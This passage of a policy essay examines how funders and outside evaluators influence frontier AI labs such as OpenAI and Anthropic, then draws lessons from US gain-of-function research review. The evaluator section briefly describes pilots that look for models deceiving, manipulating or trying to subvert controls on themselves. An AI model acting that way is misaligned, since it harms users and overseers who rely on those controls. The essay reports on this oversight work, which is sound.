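Open Philanthropy planned informal reviews every year and a deeper one after three years. It would renew its funding only if OpenAI looked like a significant force for reducing AI risk, or if Open Philanthropy's involvement was tangibly moving OpenAI in that direction. Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published the deeper review, but some of the review's questions can be answered from the public record.

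OpenAI is still a leading AI lab. Open Philanthropy recognized its importance when few others did, and that importance makes it matter more whether the grant helped or harmed.

There is little evidence of a concrete difference. Moskovitz has said that it is hard to establish what any one director changed. He described Karnofsky as "holding space" for safety and governance concerns and encouraging the other leaders to spend time on them, but this description doesn't identify a decision that came out differently. The largest decision of Karnofsky's term was probably the creation of the profit-making arm in 2019, when OpenAI capped investors' returns and left the non-profit's board in control. Karnofsky may have helped to secure those protections, but nothing public shows that he did, and OpenAI removed the cap when it restructured in 2025.

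In 2017 Open Philanthropy called OpenAI's leaders "highly value-aligned" and knew of no clear disagreements. Within four years, Dario Amodei and several colleagues had left OpenAI because they distrusted Altman. Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, the year his wife, Daniela Amodei, co-founded Anthropic. His marriage to the president of a competitor would have made it very hard for him to stay.

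The grant's main benefit, the board seat, therefore lasted about four years and cost about $7.5 million a year. Open Philanthropy had wanted to be close to OpenAI when powerful AI arrived, but its seat ended the year before ChatGPT came out.

Open Philanthropy still had an indirect connection to the board through Helen Toner, a former employee who joined it later in 2021. She was one of the directors who dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. According to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), a staff revolt and pressure from investors brought Altman back four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

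An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to worries about AI safety. The crisis therefore did not test whether a board can stop a dangerous release. But it showed that a majority of directors, acting with clear legal authority, could not make their decision last once staff and investors opposed it. A funder with one board seat has much less power than that majority had.

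### What each arrangement lets a funder stop

| Arrangement | What the holder can stop | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One board seat | Nothing alone, though a director can argue, vote and see internal information | Karnofsky at OpenAI |
| A majority of the board | In law, almost anything | OpenAI's directors in 2023 |
| Voting shares | Only what the holder has enough votes to block | Anthropic's public shareholders |
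| Non-voting shares | Nothing | FTX's stake in Anthropic |
| Grant conditions | The funder's own later payments, and any work the conditions name | NIH's limit on virus growth in Wuhan |
| Contractual access | Nothing, though the holder may be able to publish what it finds | METR at Anthropic |

Grant conditions are the only arrangement in the table that ties money directly to stopping a particular piece of work. They depend on the recipient reporting honestly and the funder enforcing them, and public agencies have more practice at enforcement than private donors. Open Philanthropy's yearly instalments were a large part of OpenAI's budget, so a threat to stop paying could have influenced OpenAI. But the grant was for general support, and its published terms listed no action by OpenAI that would end the payments.

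Funders have most power over a lab before they pay. In an internal message about raising money from Gulf states, Dario Amodei acknowledged that the implicit promise of future investment could give the investors "some soft power". Any backer whose next payment a lab needs has the same kind of power. Google holds non-voting shares in Anthropic but can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, which gives Anthropic a strong reason to increase its revenue. A safety-motivated funder could in principle tie money to safety targets, but none is publicly known to have offered a frontier lab a comparable sum on those terms.

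Spoken assurances are even weaker. After talking with Amodei, Moskovitz reportedly believed that Anthropic had committed not to advance the frontier of AI capabilities. Nishad Singh, the FTX executive who invested in the second round, reportedly had the same impression. In March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and presented it as an advance on the frontier. Some employees later said that holding back had once been a priority but never a commitment. This may all have been a misunderstanding, but nobody has produced a written promise, and without one the investors had nothing to enforce.

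### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October before selling shares to the public, describes five classes of shares.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on most matters | No |
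| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

An early backer who holds Class A shares has the same vote per share as someone who bought one on the stock exchange last month. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the filing's warning that these shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote. They get a real say only if the founders cannot agree, because the votes from the founders' special share are then split the way the Class A votes are. The founders lose that share once the company that holds it has had fewer than three of them in it for 90 days.

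Each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares. Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into its Public Benefit Fund, so each founder must own about 1.4% and all seven together about a tenth. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave the seven with about 2% of the company and the same 50.1% of the votes. Giving shares to a charity does not always transfer the votes either, since Rijo found two agreements among the filing's exhibits that irrevocably give Amodei the votes of shares held by charities.

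Founder control can help safety, because most people who buy shares want profits, and founders who can ignore them are free to delay a product. But the arrangement that protects Anthropic from investors impatient for profits also limits the influence of investors who are worried about safety.

The trust is the main check on the founders. Its trustees, who are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic, can appoint and remove four of the seven directors. On 22 October, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, described the trust as an opaque body that could block major decisions under undisclosed rules. Four days later, Anthropic published the trust agreement with its filing because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. It had not disclosed the agreement during years of private funding.

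The trust can also lose its majority on the board. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that early in October the board had three directors elected by the trust, three elected by shareholders, and an empty seat that belonged to the trust. The chief executive, Amodei, decides ties, so if the two groups had disagreed then, he could have settled the matter.

Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the structure was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" who serve as trustees. The founders had helped choose the first trustees. Frazier also couldn't find any explicit rule that decisions about a powerful but possibly dangerous model must go to the board. If the trust objected to a release, it might have to act slowly, by replacing directors.

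Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. The backgrounds of its four trustees in October fit that description. One runs a global health charity, another runs a national security think tank, and the other two are the former central banker Ben Bernanke and a Harvard physicist. They may be good at spotting a badly run company, but they would have to rely on others to tell them whether a model is dangerous.

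Employees disagree with some of this criticism. One who joined in 2021 wrote that he would resign if Anthropic abolished the trust without a good replacement. When critics complained that the trust had been slow to appoint directors, he replied that it was fine to take a few months to find the right person. A critic in the same discussion accepted that the trust had legal control but thought Anthropic's leaders had a great deal of practical influence over its appointments. There is no publicly known case of the trust overruling the founders, which may be because it has never needed to or because it is unwilling.

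OpenAI's non-profit foundation has stronger powers on paper. It can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, its safety committee can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's safety thresholds. However, many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and Altman or someone he designates makes the initial decision on whether a model is safe enough to release. Two foundation directors have more distance from the business. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano joined that board in September 2026 and is a non-voting observer on the company's board. Christiano is not known to have paid for his seat, which suggests that expertise can sometimes get a safety researcher into the boardroom without a grant.

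### Access without capital

Safety organisations can also gain access to a lab without funding it. In September 2026, Amodei promised to embed outside evaluators at Anthropic and give them access similar to employees'. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the next month that METR had started. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR staff work there using company equipment and internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require them to remove certain sensitive information.

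In the simple model, this kind of partnership adds almost no direct acceleration, because the lab receives no money for capability work. It also has an advantage over a board seat, because an evaluator's job is to tell other people what they learn, which a director normally has to keep confidential.

How much an evaluator can tell readers depends on its contract. For its November assessment of Anthropic's pace, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed information and whether its findings depended on what was missing. It disclosed both, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers could not check the conclusion themselves, but they knew how much they were taking on trust.

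On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The assessors must disclose conflicts of interest. They can publish independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay.

Transluce's and Apollo Research's agreements are narrower than METR's at Anthropic. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site, reviewing how well OpenAI's tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which a team of six is looking for models that try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors, during training, testing or use inside the company. Apollo made sure that it could publicly explain the limits of its work, which it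 calls "meta-transparency".

Apollo needed that right within three weeks. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Apollo might therefore be unable to determine whether the models could act against users, or whether OpenAI's safeguards would catch the models if they did.

Other researchers had already told NPR, in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), that the programme fell far short of the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed, but welcomed the programme because OpenAI had chosen credible partners when nobody was forcing it to act.

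A more basic objection applies to Anthropic's arrangement too. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that governments place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers that METR is too small and too close to the company, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. A bank has no such power over its supervisor. This is a good objection to calling METR a regulator, but METR can still be useful by reporting what it sees. In May it publicly disputed part of one of Anthropic's risk reports, and Anthropic still gave it the new access afterwards.

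### How access can mislead

A lab also gains from letting evaluators in, because their presence makes it look trustworthy. How much of that trust it deserves depends on which problems the evaluators could have found.

Suppose people think there is a 50% chance that a lab's models have a serious fault. An evaluator with full access would find such a fault 80% of the time and would never raise a false alarm. If the evaluator reports no fault, the chance that one exists falls to 17%. If the lab restricts access so that the evaluator would find the fault only 20% of the time, the same report lowers the chance only to 44%. If the public reacts to both reports in the same way, the lab gains a good deal of undeserved trust by restricting access.

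Apollo's right to describe its limits matters because a reader who knows about the restrictions can give a clean report less weight. But a customer or a politician may hear only that independent experts examined the model. The same risk comes with a grant or an investment, and a funder has even less control than an evaluator over how a lab uses its name.

Access may still be better than funding for anyone who mainly wants information, because an evaluator doesn't have to pay for capability work and can leave at any time and publicly explain why. In 2017, though, labs were not offering outsiders employee-like access, so a funder could reasonably have thought that a board seat was the only way to get that information.

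### Personal ties

Open Philanthropy's 2017 page on its grant to OpenAI disclosed close ties between the two organisations. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, then researchers at OpenAI, were also technical advisers to Open Philanthropy. Both lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy had relied largely on its technical advisers to judge which labs best fitted its criteria. OpenAI staff reviewed the explanation of the grant before publication.

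Some of the people who helped Open Philanthropy judge the recipient worked for it, and friendship may have made its leaders seem more trustworthy than they would have seemed to a stranger. This doesn't show that the grant was a favour. Open Philanthropy also talked to other labs and safety organisations, and in such a small field, most people who understood the technology well enough to advise a donor probably worked at one of a few labs.

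The same problem affects the evaluators. Gyges quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts lab staff. He points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest. Anthropic requires evaluators to be independent in a narrower sense, such as holding no shares in the company they evaluate.

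### Why Wei Dai did not invest

Wei Dai gave two main reasons for declining to invest in Anthropic. He did not want to signal approval of its plans and views on safety, or to become personally involved in work that he thought raised the risk of catastrophe. He also wanted to avoid a conflict of interest, by which he meant becoming biased in Anthropic's favour in what he thought and said. Jaan Tallinn has said that the first reason made him hesitate too, but he invested anyway.

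Even an honest investor who discloses everything may be biased, because owning part of a company gives them a reason to notice good news about it and excuse the bad. Disclosure warns other people about this bias but does not help the investor think more clearly.

Another participant asked whether he regretted it, since the stake would by then have been worth about 350 times as much and he could have given the money away. He did not, because he finds it hard to identify people or projects he can trust not to do more harm than good, and he has often regretted directing resources to others. For example, he had wanted MIRI to campaign for a pause in AI development while it was trying to build safe AI itself. Now that MIRI does campaign for one, he worries that it focuses too much on misalignment and is too sure of its case.

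His answer exposes a gap in the policy of investing in AI and spending the profits on safety. The grants are meant to offset any harm the investment did, but they may also do harm. In the simple model, G is larger than zero only if the funder is good at choosing what to support. Wei Dai's doubts do not refute the policy for a donor who is more confident in their own choices, but that donor should explain why they are confident.

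### When safety budgets rise with AI shares

The conflict is larger for a donor who plans to give the profits away. Suppose a donor holds $1 billion of a lab's shares and intends to spend all of it on safety. A public warning that lowered the share price by 2% would cut future grants by $20 million, so the donor could sincerely conclude that keeping quiet does more good.

Many safety donors are now in a similar position. According to one financial analysis written for them, their combined endowment is mostly Anthropic shares, though investors starting afresh would put only a small fraction of their money in the company. The analysis gives financial reasons for selling, but selling would also mean that donors had less money to lose by criticising Anthropic.

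The founders' pledges could make the problem much bigger. They have pledged 80% of their shares, or about 8% of Anthropic. If the company is worth $1 trillion, that is $80 billion, nearly 2,000 times what the Survival and Flourishing Fund, one of Tallinn's main channels for grants, gave in 2024. Much of the money may go to causes other than AI safety, but a safety group hoping for some of it has a reason to soften its criticism of Anthropic. Some people in the field say that groups already hesitate to campaign for policies that might hurt the company because they fear losing funding. The evidence for this is anecdotal, and groups that keep quiet for this reason are unlikely to say so.

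A pledge to give away 80% weakens a founder's motive to enrich themselves, because they keep only a fifth of the gains. But the amount available for causes they care about still rises with the share price, so the pledge protects against greed better than against wishful thinking.

### What insiders know

Defenders reply that people close to a lab know far more about it than its critics do. The Anthropic employee who would resign over the trust says that a long critique of the company got many facts wrong. His detailed views are based partly on information that is not public, and he says he would have quit and spoken out years ago if he agreed with the critics. Such testimony deserves some weight, because outsiders usually cannot see which releases a company cancelled.

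Outsiders cannot check private information, and the people who have it usually have a stake in the company. This employee has at least tried to address that. Before he joined, and later as new policies appeared, he wrote down what would make him leave. He also decided that neither his pay nor the donations he had pledged would count as reasons to stay. Conditions written in advance are harder to change unconsciously. They would be more useful to outsiders if he published them in full, which he has declined to do.

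Disclosure also helps. Open Philanthropy's critics know about the shared house and the engagement because Open Philanthropy told them. But readers can't calculate how much a friendship should lower their trust in a judgement. Letting someone without those ties make the decision, or at least publish a separate opinion on it, would help more. Investors could likewise sell their shares or leave public assessments of the company to people who own none.

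### How to tell whether influence is real

The best evidence of a funder's influence would be a decision that cost the lab money and that the lab would not have made without the funder. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that investors test whether the authority to pause a release remains in place after a missed revenue target. A pause when revenue is growing quickly and no rival is close would be much weaker evidence.

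Few publicly known events come close to meeting this standard. Anthropic gave up a possible commercial lead when it held back the first Claude in 2022, but its founders appear to have made that choice themselves. The release of Claude 3 Opus went against what at least two investors had expected. Karnofsky is not publicly known to have changed any decision to the company's disadvantage during his years on OpenAI's board.

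The most promising case of influence involves METR, which owned no shares in Anthropic. Anthropic said that it had met its own acceleration threshold five days after METR published its estimate, and METR's work may have contributed to that announcement. But Anthropic had already warned prospective shareholders that it might soon meet the threshold, and companies selling shares can be sued for leaving out risks. Announcing a danger also costs a company less than delaying a product because of it.

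Outsiders will more easily see what happens to people who deliver bad news. If METR keeps its access after several unwelcome reports, and OpenAI invites Apollo back after its complaint, both arrangements will look more serious. If the trust overrules Anthropic's founders on something expensive, and its decision stands for longer than the four days that the OpenAI directors' decision did, critics will have to take the trust more seriously too.

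A funder can make such tests stricter by writing down, before paying, which decision the money should change and by when. Open Philanthropy's three questions were a good start, but Open Philanthropy didn't say what result would count as failure. If a funder can't point to any changed decision by the last instalment, it should set the part of B that depends on influence close to zero and ask whether the grant is still worth making for the safety research alone.

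## Review of risk and benefit before money is granted

A funder that judges its grants against its own criteria may judge them generously. Since 2017, the US government has tried to have a separate panel review each of the riskiest pathogen research projects before an agency funds it. No comparable panel reviews donations or investments before they reach a frontier AI lab, so the best evidence on whether such review works comes from virology.

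### What the advisory board recommended in 2016

When the White House paused funding in October 2014, it asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which had reviewed the bird flu papers, how agencies should judge such proposals. The board considered Gryphon's study, Selgelid's ethical analysis and two public workshops. According to NSABB's *Meeting Summary* (2016), it voted unanimously on 24 May 2016 to adopt a working group's report with small changes.

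The NSABB Working Group's *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016) concluded that most gain-of-function research needed no extra oversight. It recommended additional review only for work that could reasonably be expected to produce a pathogen that would both probably spread widely and uncontrollably among people and probably cause serious illness or death. This test applied to the end product, so a project could need the review even if the original virus had neither property.

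The working group thought that some studies should not go ahead, because their benefits could not justify their risks. It declined to list them because a fixed list would soon be out of date. A new treatment can make an experiment less dangerous, and a new disease can make it more useful. The group instead wrote eight principles, all of which a project would have to satisfy to receive money.

The board also wanted an independent body to check how well the reviews worked and a system for collecting data on laboratory accidents and near misses. It wanted oversight to cover all such research in the United States or by American companies, whoever paid for it. Its chair, Samuel Stanley, told the meeting that research open to misuse is very difficult to manage at the publication stage. The board had faced this problem itself, because the airborne bird flu viruses already existed when it first saw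 the papers about them.

A late change made the review easier to pass. A speaker pointed out that the draft was unclear about whether a safer alternative had to answer the same question as the proposed experiment or only a similar one. The board decided that it had to answer the same question. HHS already used this narrow test for bird flu, and Lipsitch and Galvani had wanted to broaden it.

### The 2017 framework, step by step

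In January 2017, the White House science office, OSTP, turned the board's advice into guidance. OSTP's *Recommended Policy Guidance for Departmental Development of Review Mechanisms* (2017) allowed an agency to end its part of the funding pause once it had set up a suitable review. The guidance was not binding and provided no money for the reviews. HHS, the health department that includes NIH, issued its own version that December. NIH lifted its pause on 19 December, as announced in its *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017).

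HHS's *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research* (2017) sets out this process:

1. The funding agency, in practice NIH, puts the proposal through its normal scientific review.
2. If the agency is considering paying for the work, it decides whether the work is "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. This means a pathogen that has the board's two properties because someone has made it spread more easily or cause worse disease. Natural viruses, disease surveillance and vaccine production do not count.
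3. The agency refers any such proposal to a department-level panel with expertise in fields such as biosafety, security, law and ethics.
4. The panel examines the project's risks and benefits and its plan for reducing the risks.
5. The panel recommends funding, refusal, or funding on conditions, such as changes to the experiments.
6. The agency makes the decision, writes any conditions into the award and reports the outcome to HHS and OSTP.

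The panel applies eight criteria:

1. Independent experts have found the research scientifically sound.
2. The pathogen is a credible source of a future human pandemic.
3. The potential benefits to society justify the potential risks.
4. No feasible, equally effective and less risky method could address the same question.
5. The researchers and their institution have shown that they can do the work safely and respond quickly to accidents and security breaches.
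6. The researchers can be expected to communicate the results responsibly.
7. The type of funding allows the government and the institution to manage the risks throughout the project.
8. The research is ethically justifiable.

If a project fails any of these, the panel is supposed to recommend against funding it.

HHS took most of the list from the board but loosened some of the wording. The board had required research to have a high impact on its field, while HHS required only that the research be sound. The board had also required that the pathogen be able to arise naturally, which would exclude a strain that only a laboratory was likely to produce. HHS's phrase, "a credible source of a potential future human pandemic", may not exclude such a strain, because it could also cause a pandemic if it escaped.

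### Four referrals in almost eight years

By July 2025, NIH had referred four projects to the panel. The first two were bird flu projects that NIH had funded in 2013 and then paused. The panel reviewed them in 2018, and they continued. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) describes a third, also on influenza, which the panel found acceptable with extra precautions. NIH funded it only after the researchers switched to methods that did not involve an enhanced pathogen. The fourth received no money.

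According to GAO, all three projects that received funding first had to change or drop some of their work. For two of the four projects, the panel recommended changes that would raise the benefits and lower the risks, but concluded that no feasible, less risky method could address the same research question. One would expect that conclusion, given how the board had worded the test for alternative methods.

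It is harder to tell whether four referrals was the right number. NIH told GAO that between late 2017 and mid-2024 it supported about 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the pathogens and toxins covered by federal rules on research open to misuse. Most of these probably had nothing to do with making a pathogen more dangerous. NIH may have referred so few projects because such work is rare, because researchers avoided proposing it, or because the agency missed some of it. The public record covers only the projects NIH referred, so it cannot show which explanation is correct.

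### Agencies that judge what they fund

The panel can review only what a funding agency sends it, and GAO found in 2023 that HHS had never defined "reasonably anticipated". One expert told GAO that some people could take the phrase to mean more likely than not, and others to mean certain. Under either reading, an agency would not have to refer an experiment with a 20% chance of producing an enhanced pathogen that could cause a pandemic, although the review was meant to catch that sort of risk.

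HHS officials agreed that a clearer definition would help. NIH officials thought the wording was adequate, but the NIH institute for infectious diseases, which funds most of this research, had instructed its staff in its own written guidance to refer a project if in doubt. The instruction was sensible, though it applied to only one of NIH's 27 institutes and centres.

The institute that wanted to fund a project also decided whether it needed outside review and, later, whether to accept the panel's advice. OSTP had encouraged agencies to give oversight to people who did not report to the head of the office proposing to fund the work. The department-level panel provided some of that independence, but the institute's own staff and committee decided which projects to refer to it. GAO found that the institute had followed the panel's recommendations when it added conditions to the two bird flu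 awards. This is evidence that the institute took the panel seriously, but it is little evidence about projects the panel never saw.

HHS also kept the names and qualifications of the panel's members secret. Officials told GAO that staff had received threats because people thought they were involved in gain-of-function research. Those threats are a good reason to withhold names, but HHS could still have described the members' expertise. GAO could not establish whether the panel had the expertise it needed, and HHS did not publicly explain how the panel applied its criteria.

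GAO recommended in 2023 that HHS define "reasonably anticipated" and publish more about the panel. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed, and it had not carried out either recommendation by December 2025. By contrast, HHS and other departments had acted on all but nine of the 58 biosafety recommendations GAO had made to them over the previous decade.

In January 2026, GAO reported that HHS agencies were still not publishing information that they already shared within the government. In December 2024, for example, they had sent the White House the results of their reviews of research that could be misused, and the steps taken to reduce the risks. Some officials supported publishing totals, such as how many projects agencies had turned down because of risk. Officials at the Food and Drug Administration said they did not publish such information because nothing required them to.

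GAO judged that HHS's written procedures were generally in line with the government's biosafety guidance. It did not check whether agencies followed the procedures or how they reviewed sub-grants (parts of a grant that the recipient passes on to another organisation), and the best-known dispute over the system involves both issues.

### The EcoHealth Alliance grant

The Intercept (2023) reports that EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit in New York, received nearly $8 million from NIH between May 2014 and July 2021. It used some of the money to help fund coronavirus research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. One grant was to study the risk that bat coronaviruses would start to infect people. In the grant's second year, EcoHealth reported that the researchers had built viruses that combined genetic material from different SARS-like viruses. NIH noticed the risk and added the condition that the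 researchers stop if an altered virus grew too well.

NIH did not send this grant to the department-level panel. Officials told GAO this was because the bat viruses had not been shown to infect people, and so were not potential pandemic pathogens, and because NIH did not expect the experiments to make them more harmful or more transmissible in humans.

The first reason is weak. The 2017 definition depends on whether the *resulting* virus could cause a pandemic. The H5N1 viruses in the 2011 experiments did not spread easily between people beforehand either, and those experiments were the main reason for having a review. The second reason is better, because the rule depends on what an experiment is expected to do. But NIH officials told GAO that they had used growth as a warning sign because there were few data on how transmissible or harmful these viruses were. With so little known, it is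 hard to see how anyone could be confident about the result. A stricter rule would have treated the lack of data as a reason to refer the project.

The dispute is also about monitoring. The HHS inspector general blamed both NIH and EcoHealth in *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023). The Intercept reports that EcoHealth did not notify NIH immediately when it should have. NIH did not follow up on one progress report until nearly two years after its due date, according to Bloomberg Law's *NIH Negligent in Canceled Wuhan Coronavirus Grant, Watchdog Says* (2023).

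The auditors questioned only $89,171, about 1% of the spending, so the main failure was poor supervision. HHS OIG still lists one of their 15 recommendations as open, which is for NIH to define what it means by "immediate" notification.

Sub-grants made supervision harder because NIH dealt with EcoHealth, which dealt with Wuhan. NIH later told EcoHealth that its agreements with sub-recipients lacked clear requirements for when reports were due and what they had to include. A condition on a grant is of little use if the laboratory doing the work has no clear duty to report. In 2022, NIH acted to end the Wuhan part of the award because EcoHealth had not monitored it adequately.

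The gaps extended beyond EcoHealth. HHS OIG's *The National Institutes of Health Did Not Receive 81 of 109 Required Audit Reports* found that NIH had not received about three-quarters of the audit reports required from foreign organisations with its grants.

In January 2025, HHS barred EcoHealth and its former president, Peter Daszak, from federal funding for five years, as Bloomberg Law's *Group Involved in Wuhan Virus Studies Debarred by US Health Dept* (2025) reported. The evidence HHS (2025) listed includes the audit, progress reports and years of letters between NIH and EcoHealth. The origin of COVID-19 is unresolved, but the faults in oversight would need fixing whatever the answer, because NIH and EcoHealth were slow to exchange information about work that NIH had identified as risky.

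### The review body of 2026

The US Government policy of July 2026 replaces the 2017 guidance, bans the most dangerous work and adds a new review. Researchers applying for federal life-science money must state in writing whether their project meets, or could turn out to meet, the policy's definition of dangerous gain-of-function research. Their institution must certify the application, under penalty of law.

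If a project might produce a dangerous result, the researcher and a committee at the institution write a risk-benefit assessment and a plan for keeping the work within the rules. A single independent review body for the whole government then advises the funding agency. It should aim to finish its review within 90 days, or 30 for urgent cases. Each year it may also audit up to 25% of negative attestations, which are statements that a project does not fall under the rules.

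| Earlier fault | What the 2026 policy changes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| "Reasonably anticipated" had no definition | A project "has the potential" for a result if experts would expect it with "non-trivial likelihood" | No figure for "non-trivial", and no definition of the "substantial risk" that makes a project banned |
| The funding agency alone chose what to refer | Researchers attest, institutions certify, and the review body can audit | The body may choose to audit very little |
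| Panel members were anonymous | The body must name its members and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest | Named members may face threats |
| Reviews were mostly secret | The body must report on its recommendations every year | It can leave out sensitive security and business information |
| Warnings from laboratories came late | Researchers must stop and report within 24 hours if work may have become dangerous gain-of-function research | Someone in the laboratory has to recognise the danger |
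| Money went to poorly supervised partners abroad | No federal money for work in "countries of concern", and a check on oversight elsewhere | Agencies still depend on what distant partners report |
| The agency could ignore the panel's advice | Nothing | The body still only makes recommendations |
| Privately funded work escaped review | Institutions with federal life-science money must report such work every year | Institutions without federal money are only encouraged to follow the rules |

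The audits are the most useful addition, because they let someone other than the funder look at projects that nobody referred. The policy caps the audit rate at 25% and sets no minimum. At the maximum rate, a researcher who files one false statement has a one-in-four chance of being audited. If ten researchers do so, auditors have a 94% chance of picking at least one of them, but on average will miss seven or eight. The audits could therefore reveal a widespread problem while missing most individual cases.

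The 24-hour rule deals with the question the EcoHealth audit left open, at least for the most dangerous results. For less clear-cut results, researchers must stop and inform the agency, but the policy does not set a 24-hour deadline.

The 2017 panel could decide that a dangerous experiment was worth its risk, whereas the new body mainly checks that a project is not banned. The new policy omits the earlier requirement that no safer method exist, although the body will write its own criteria and could restore it. Without that requirement, a legal and reasonably safe project could pass review even if a safer one would have done the same job.

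Privately funded work remains the largest gap in oversight. In 2016 the board wanted research to get the same oversight whoever funded it, and OSTP planned to consider this after the first evaluation of its guidance. Six years later, White House officials could not tell GAO how much of the riskiest research was privately funded. The 2026 policy leaves the options for covering privately funded research to a working group.

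### A worked review of an AI investment

The 2017 criteria were written for funding decisions, so they can be applied to an investment in AI. Suppose a foundation that worries about AI risk wants to put $40 million into a young frontier lab's $200 million funding round. The foundation's shares would carry no votes, and the lab would receive all the money at once. The lab promises to spend a quarter of its budget on safety research and offers the foundation quarterly meetings.

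| 2017 criterion | Question about the investment | Can it be answered? | Who could judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound research | Is the lab's safety research any good? | Partly, since plans will change | Researchers with no stake in the lab |
| Credible danger | Would the danger be likely to exist without this lab? | Yes for abilities that rivals already have, poorly for new ones | Outside evaluators and forecasters |
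| Benefits justify risks | Does the money lower the total risk? | No, the main data are missing | Nobody with much confidence |
| No safer alternative | Could the money reduce the risk in another way? | Largely | Another grantmaker, without shares |
| Safe institution | Does the lab control its models and report its mistakes? | Barely, because a young lab has little history | Evaluators with access to the lab |
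| Responsible communication | What will the lab publish, and what will it hold back? | Yes, if it has a written policy | Security and safety specialists |
| Suitable funding | Can the foundation act if something goes wrong? | Yes, and the answer is that it can't | A lawyer who reads the contract |
| Ethically justifiable | May the foundation take this risk on the public's behalf? | Only by a value judgement | A panel that includes members of the public |

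The investment fails the test of suitable funding because the foundation would have no further payments to withhold and no vote. NIH could add a condition to EcoHealth's grant in its third year because it was still paying. The foundation could fix this by paying in four instalments of $10 million, each after the first conditional on a satisfactory report from an outside evaluator. It could also ask for a written publication policy, so that the lab shares safety findings without giving rivals methods for building stronger models.

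The research and the lab's safety record are harder to judge. Reviewers could assess the safety team's current plans, but approving those plans should not count as approving the lab's whole budget for several years. HHS's panel could look at an institution's past compliance with safety rules, but an AI lab founded last year may have a clean record only because it has not yet built anything dangerous.

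The test of credible danger is meant to stop funders from creating a threat that nobody would otherwise face. If three larger companies already have models with the same abilities as the lab's, the investment probably passes. If the lab is pursuing a new approach that others have ignored, it may create a danger that would not have appeared for years, if at all. But a lab that only copies its rivals may have less to teach anyone about safety at the frontier, so evidence that helps the investment pass this test can weaken the case for its benefits.

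Whether a safer alternative exists depends on how the foundation describes its aim. To reduce the risk from AI, it could pay for university research or independent testing instead, but almost nothing could replace the grant if the aim is a relationship with this particular lab. Reviewers should judge alternatives against the broader aim of reducing risk, since that is the foundation's reason for acting. They should also find out whether the lab would give outside evaluators access without an investment.

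Comparing the risks and benefits is the hardest part. Suppose that the $40 million would bring a dangerous capability forward by one month if nobody else would have provided the money. If others would have provided 90% of it anyway, and each lost month adds 0.1 points of risk, the acceleration adds 0.01 points. If they would have provided only 50%, and each lost month adds 0.3 points, it adds 0.15 points. Rivals' reactions could add more. The lab's safety work might avert 0.05 points, which would make the investment look good on the first set of assumptions and bad on the second.

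Under a strict reading of the HHS rule, the reviewers would have to recommend refusal, because they could not say that the benefits justified the risks. That would rule out almost any investment in a frontier lab. But Gryphon could not give a well-supported figure for the absolute risk of virology experiments either, and the HHS panel still found some of them acceptable, so the panel must have relied on informed judgement. An AI panel could do the same, but it could not copy the HHS panel's standard, because HHS has never explained it in public.

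A better rule would be to publish the range and name the assumptions that determine whether the result is positive or negative. Here, the reviewers would write that the investment helps if most of the money is replaceable and probably does harm if half of it is not. The foundation could then look for evidence that the money is replaceable, such as firm offers from other investors. The reviewers could also suggest a version that does well under both assumptions, for example by moving the $40 million to safety research outside the lab. The HHS panel's record suggests that reviews help most by proposing such changes, since three of its four projects went ahead after changes.

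Evidence would not settle the ethical question, but the foundation could still learn something by asking people with no connection to the lab, including some who would bear the risk without sharing in the profits.

### Who would run such a review

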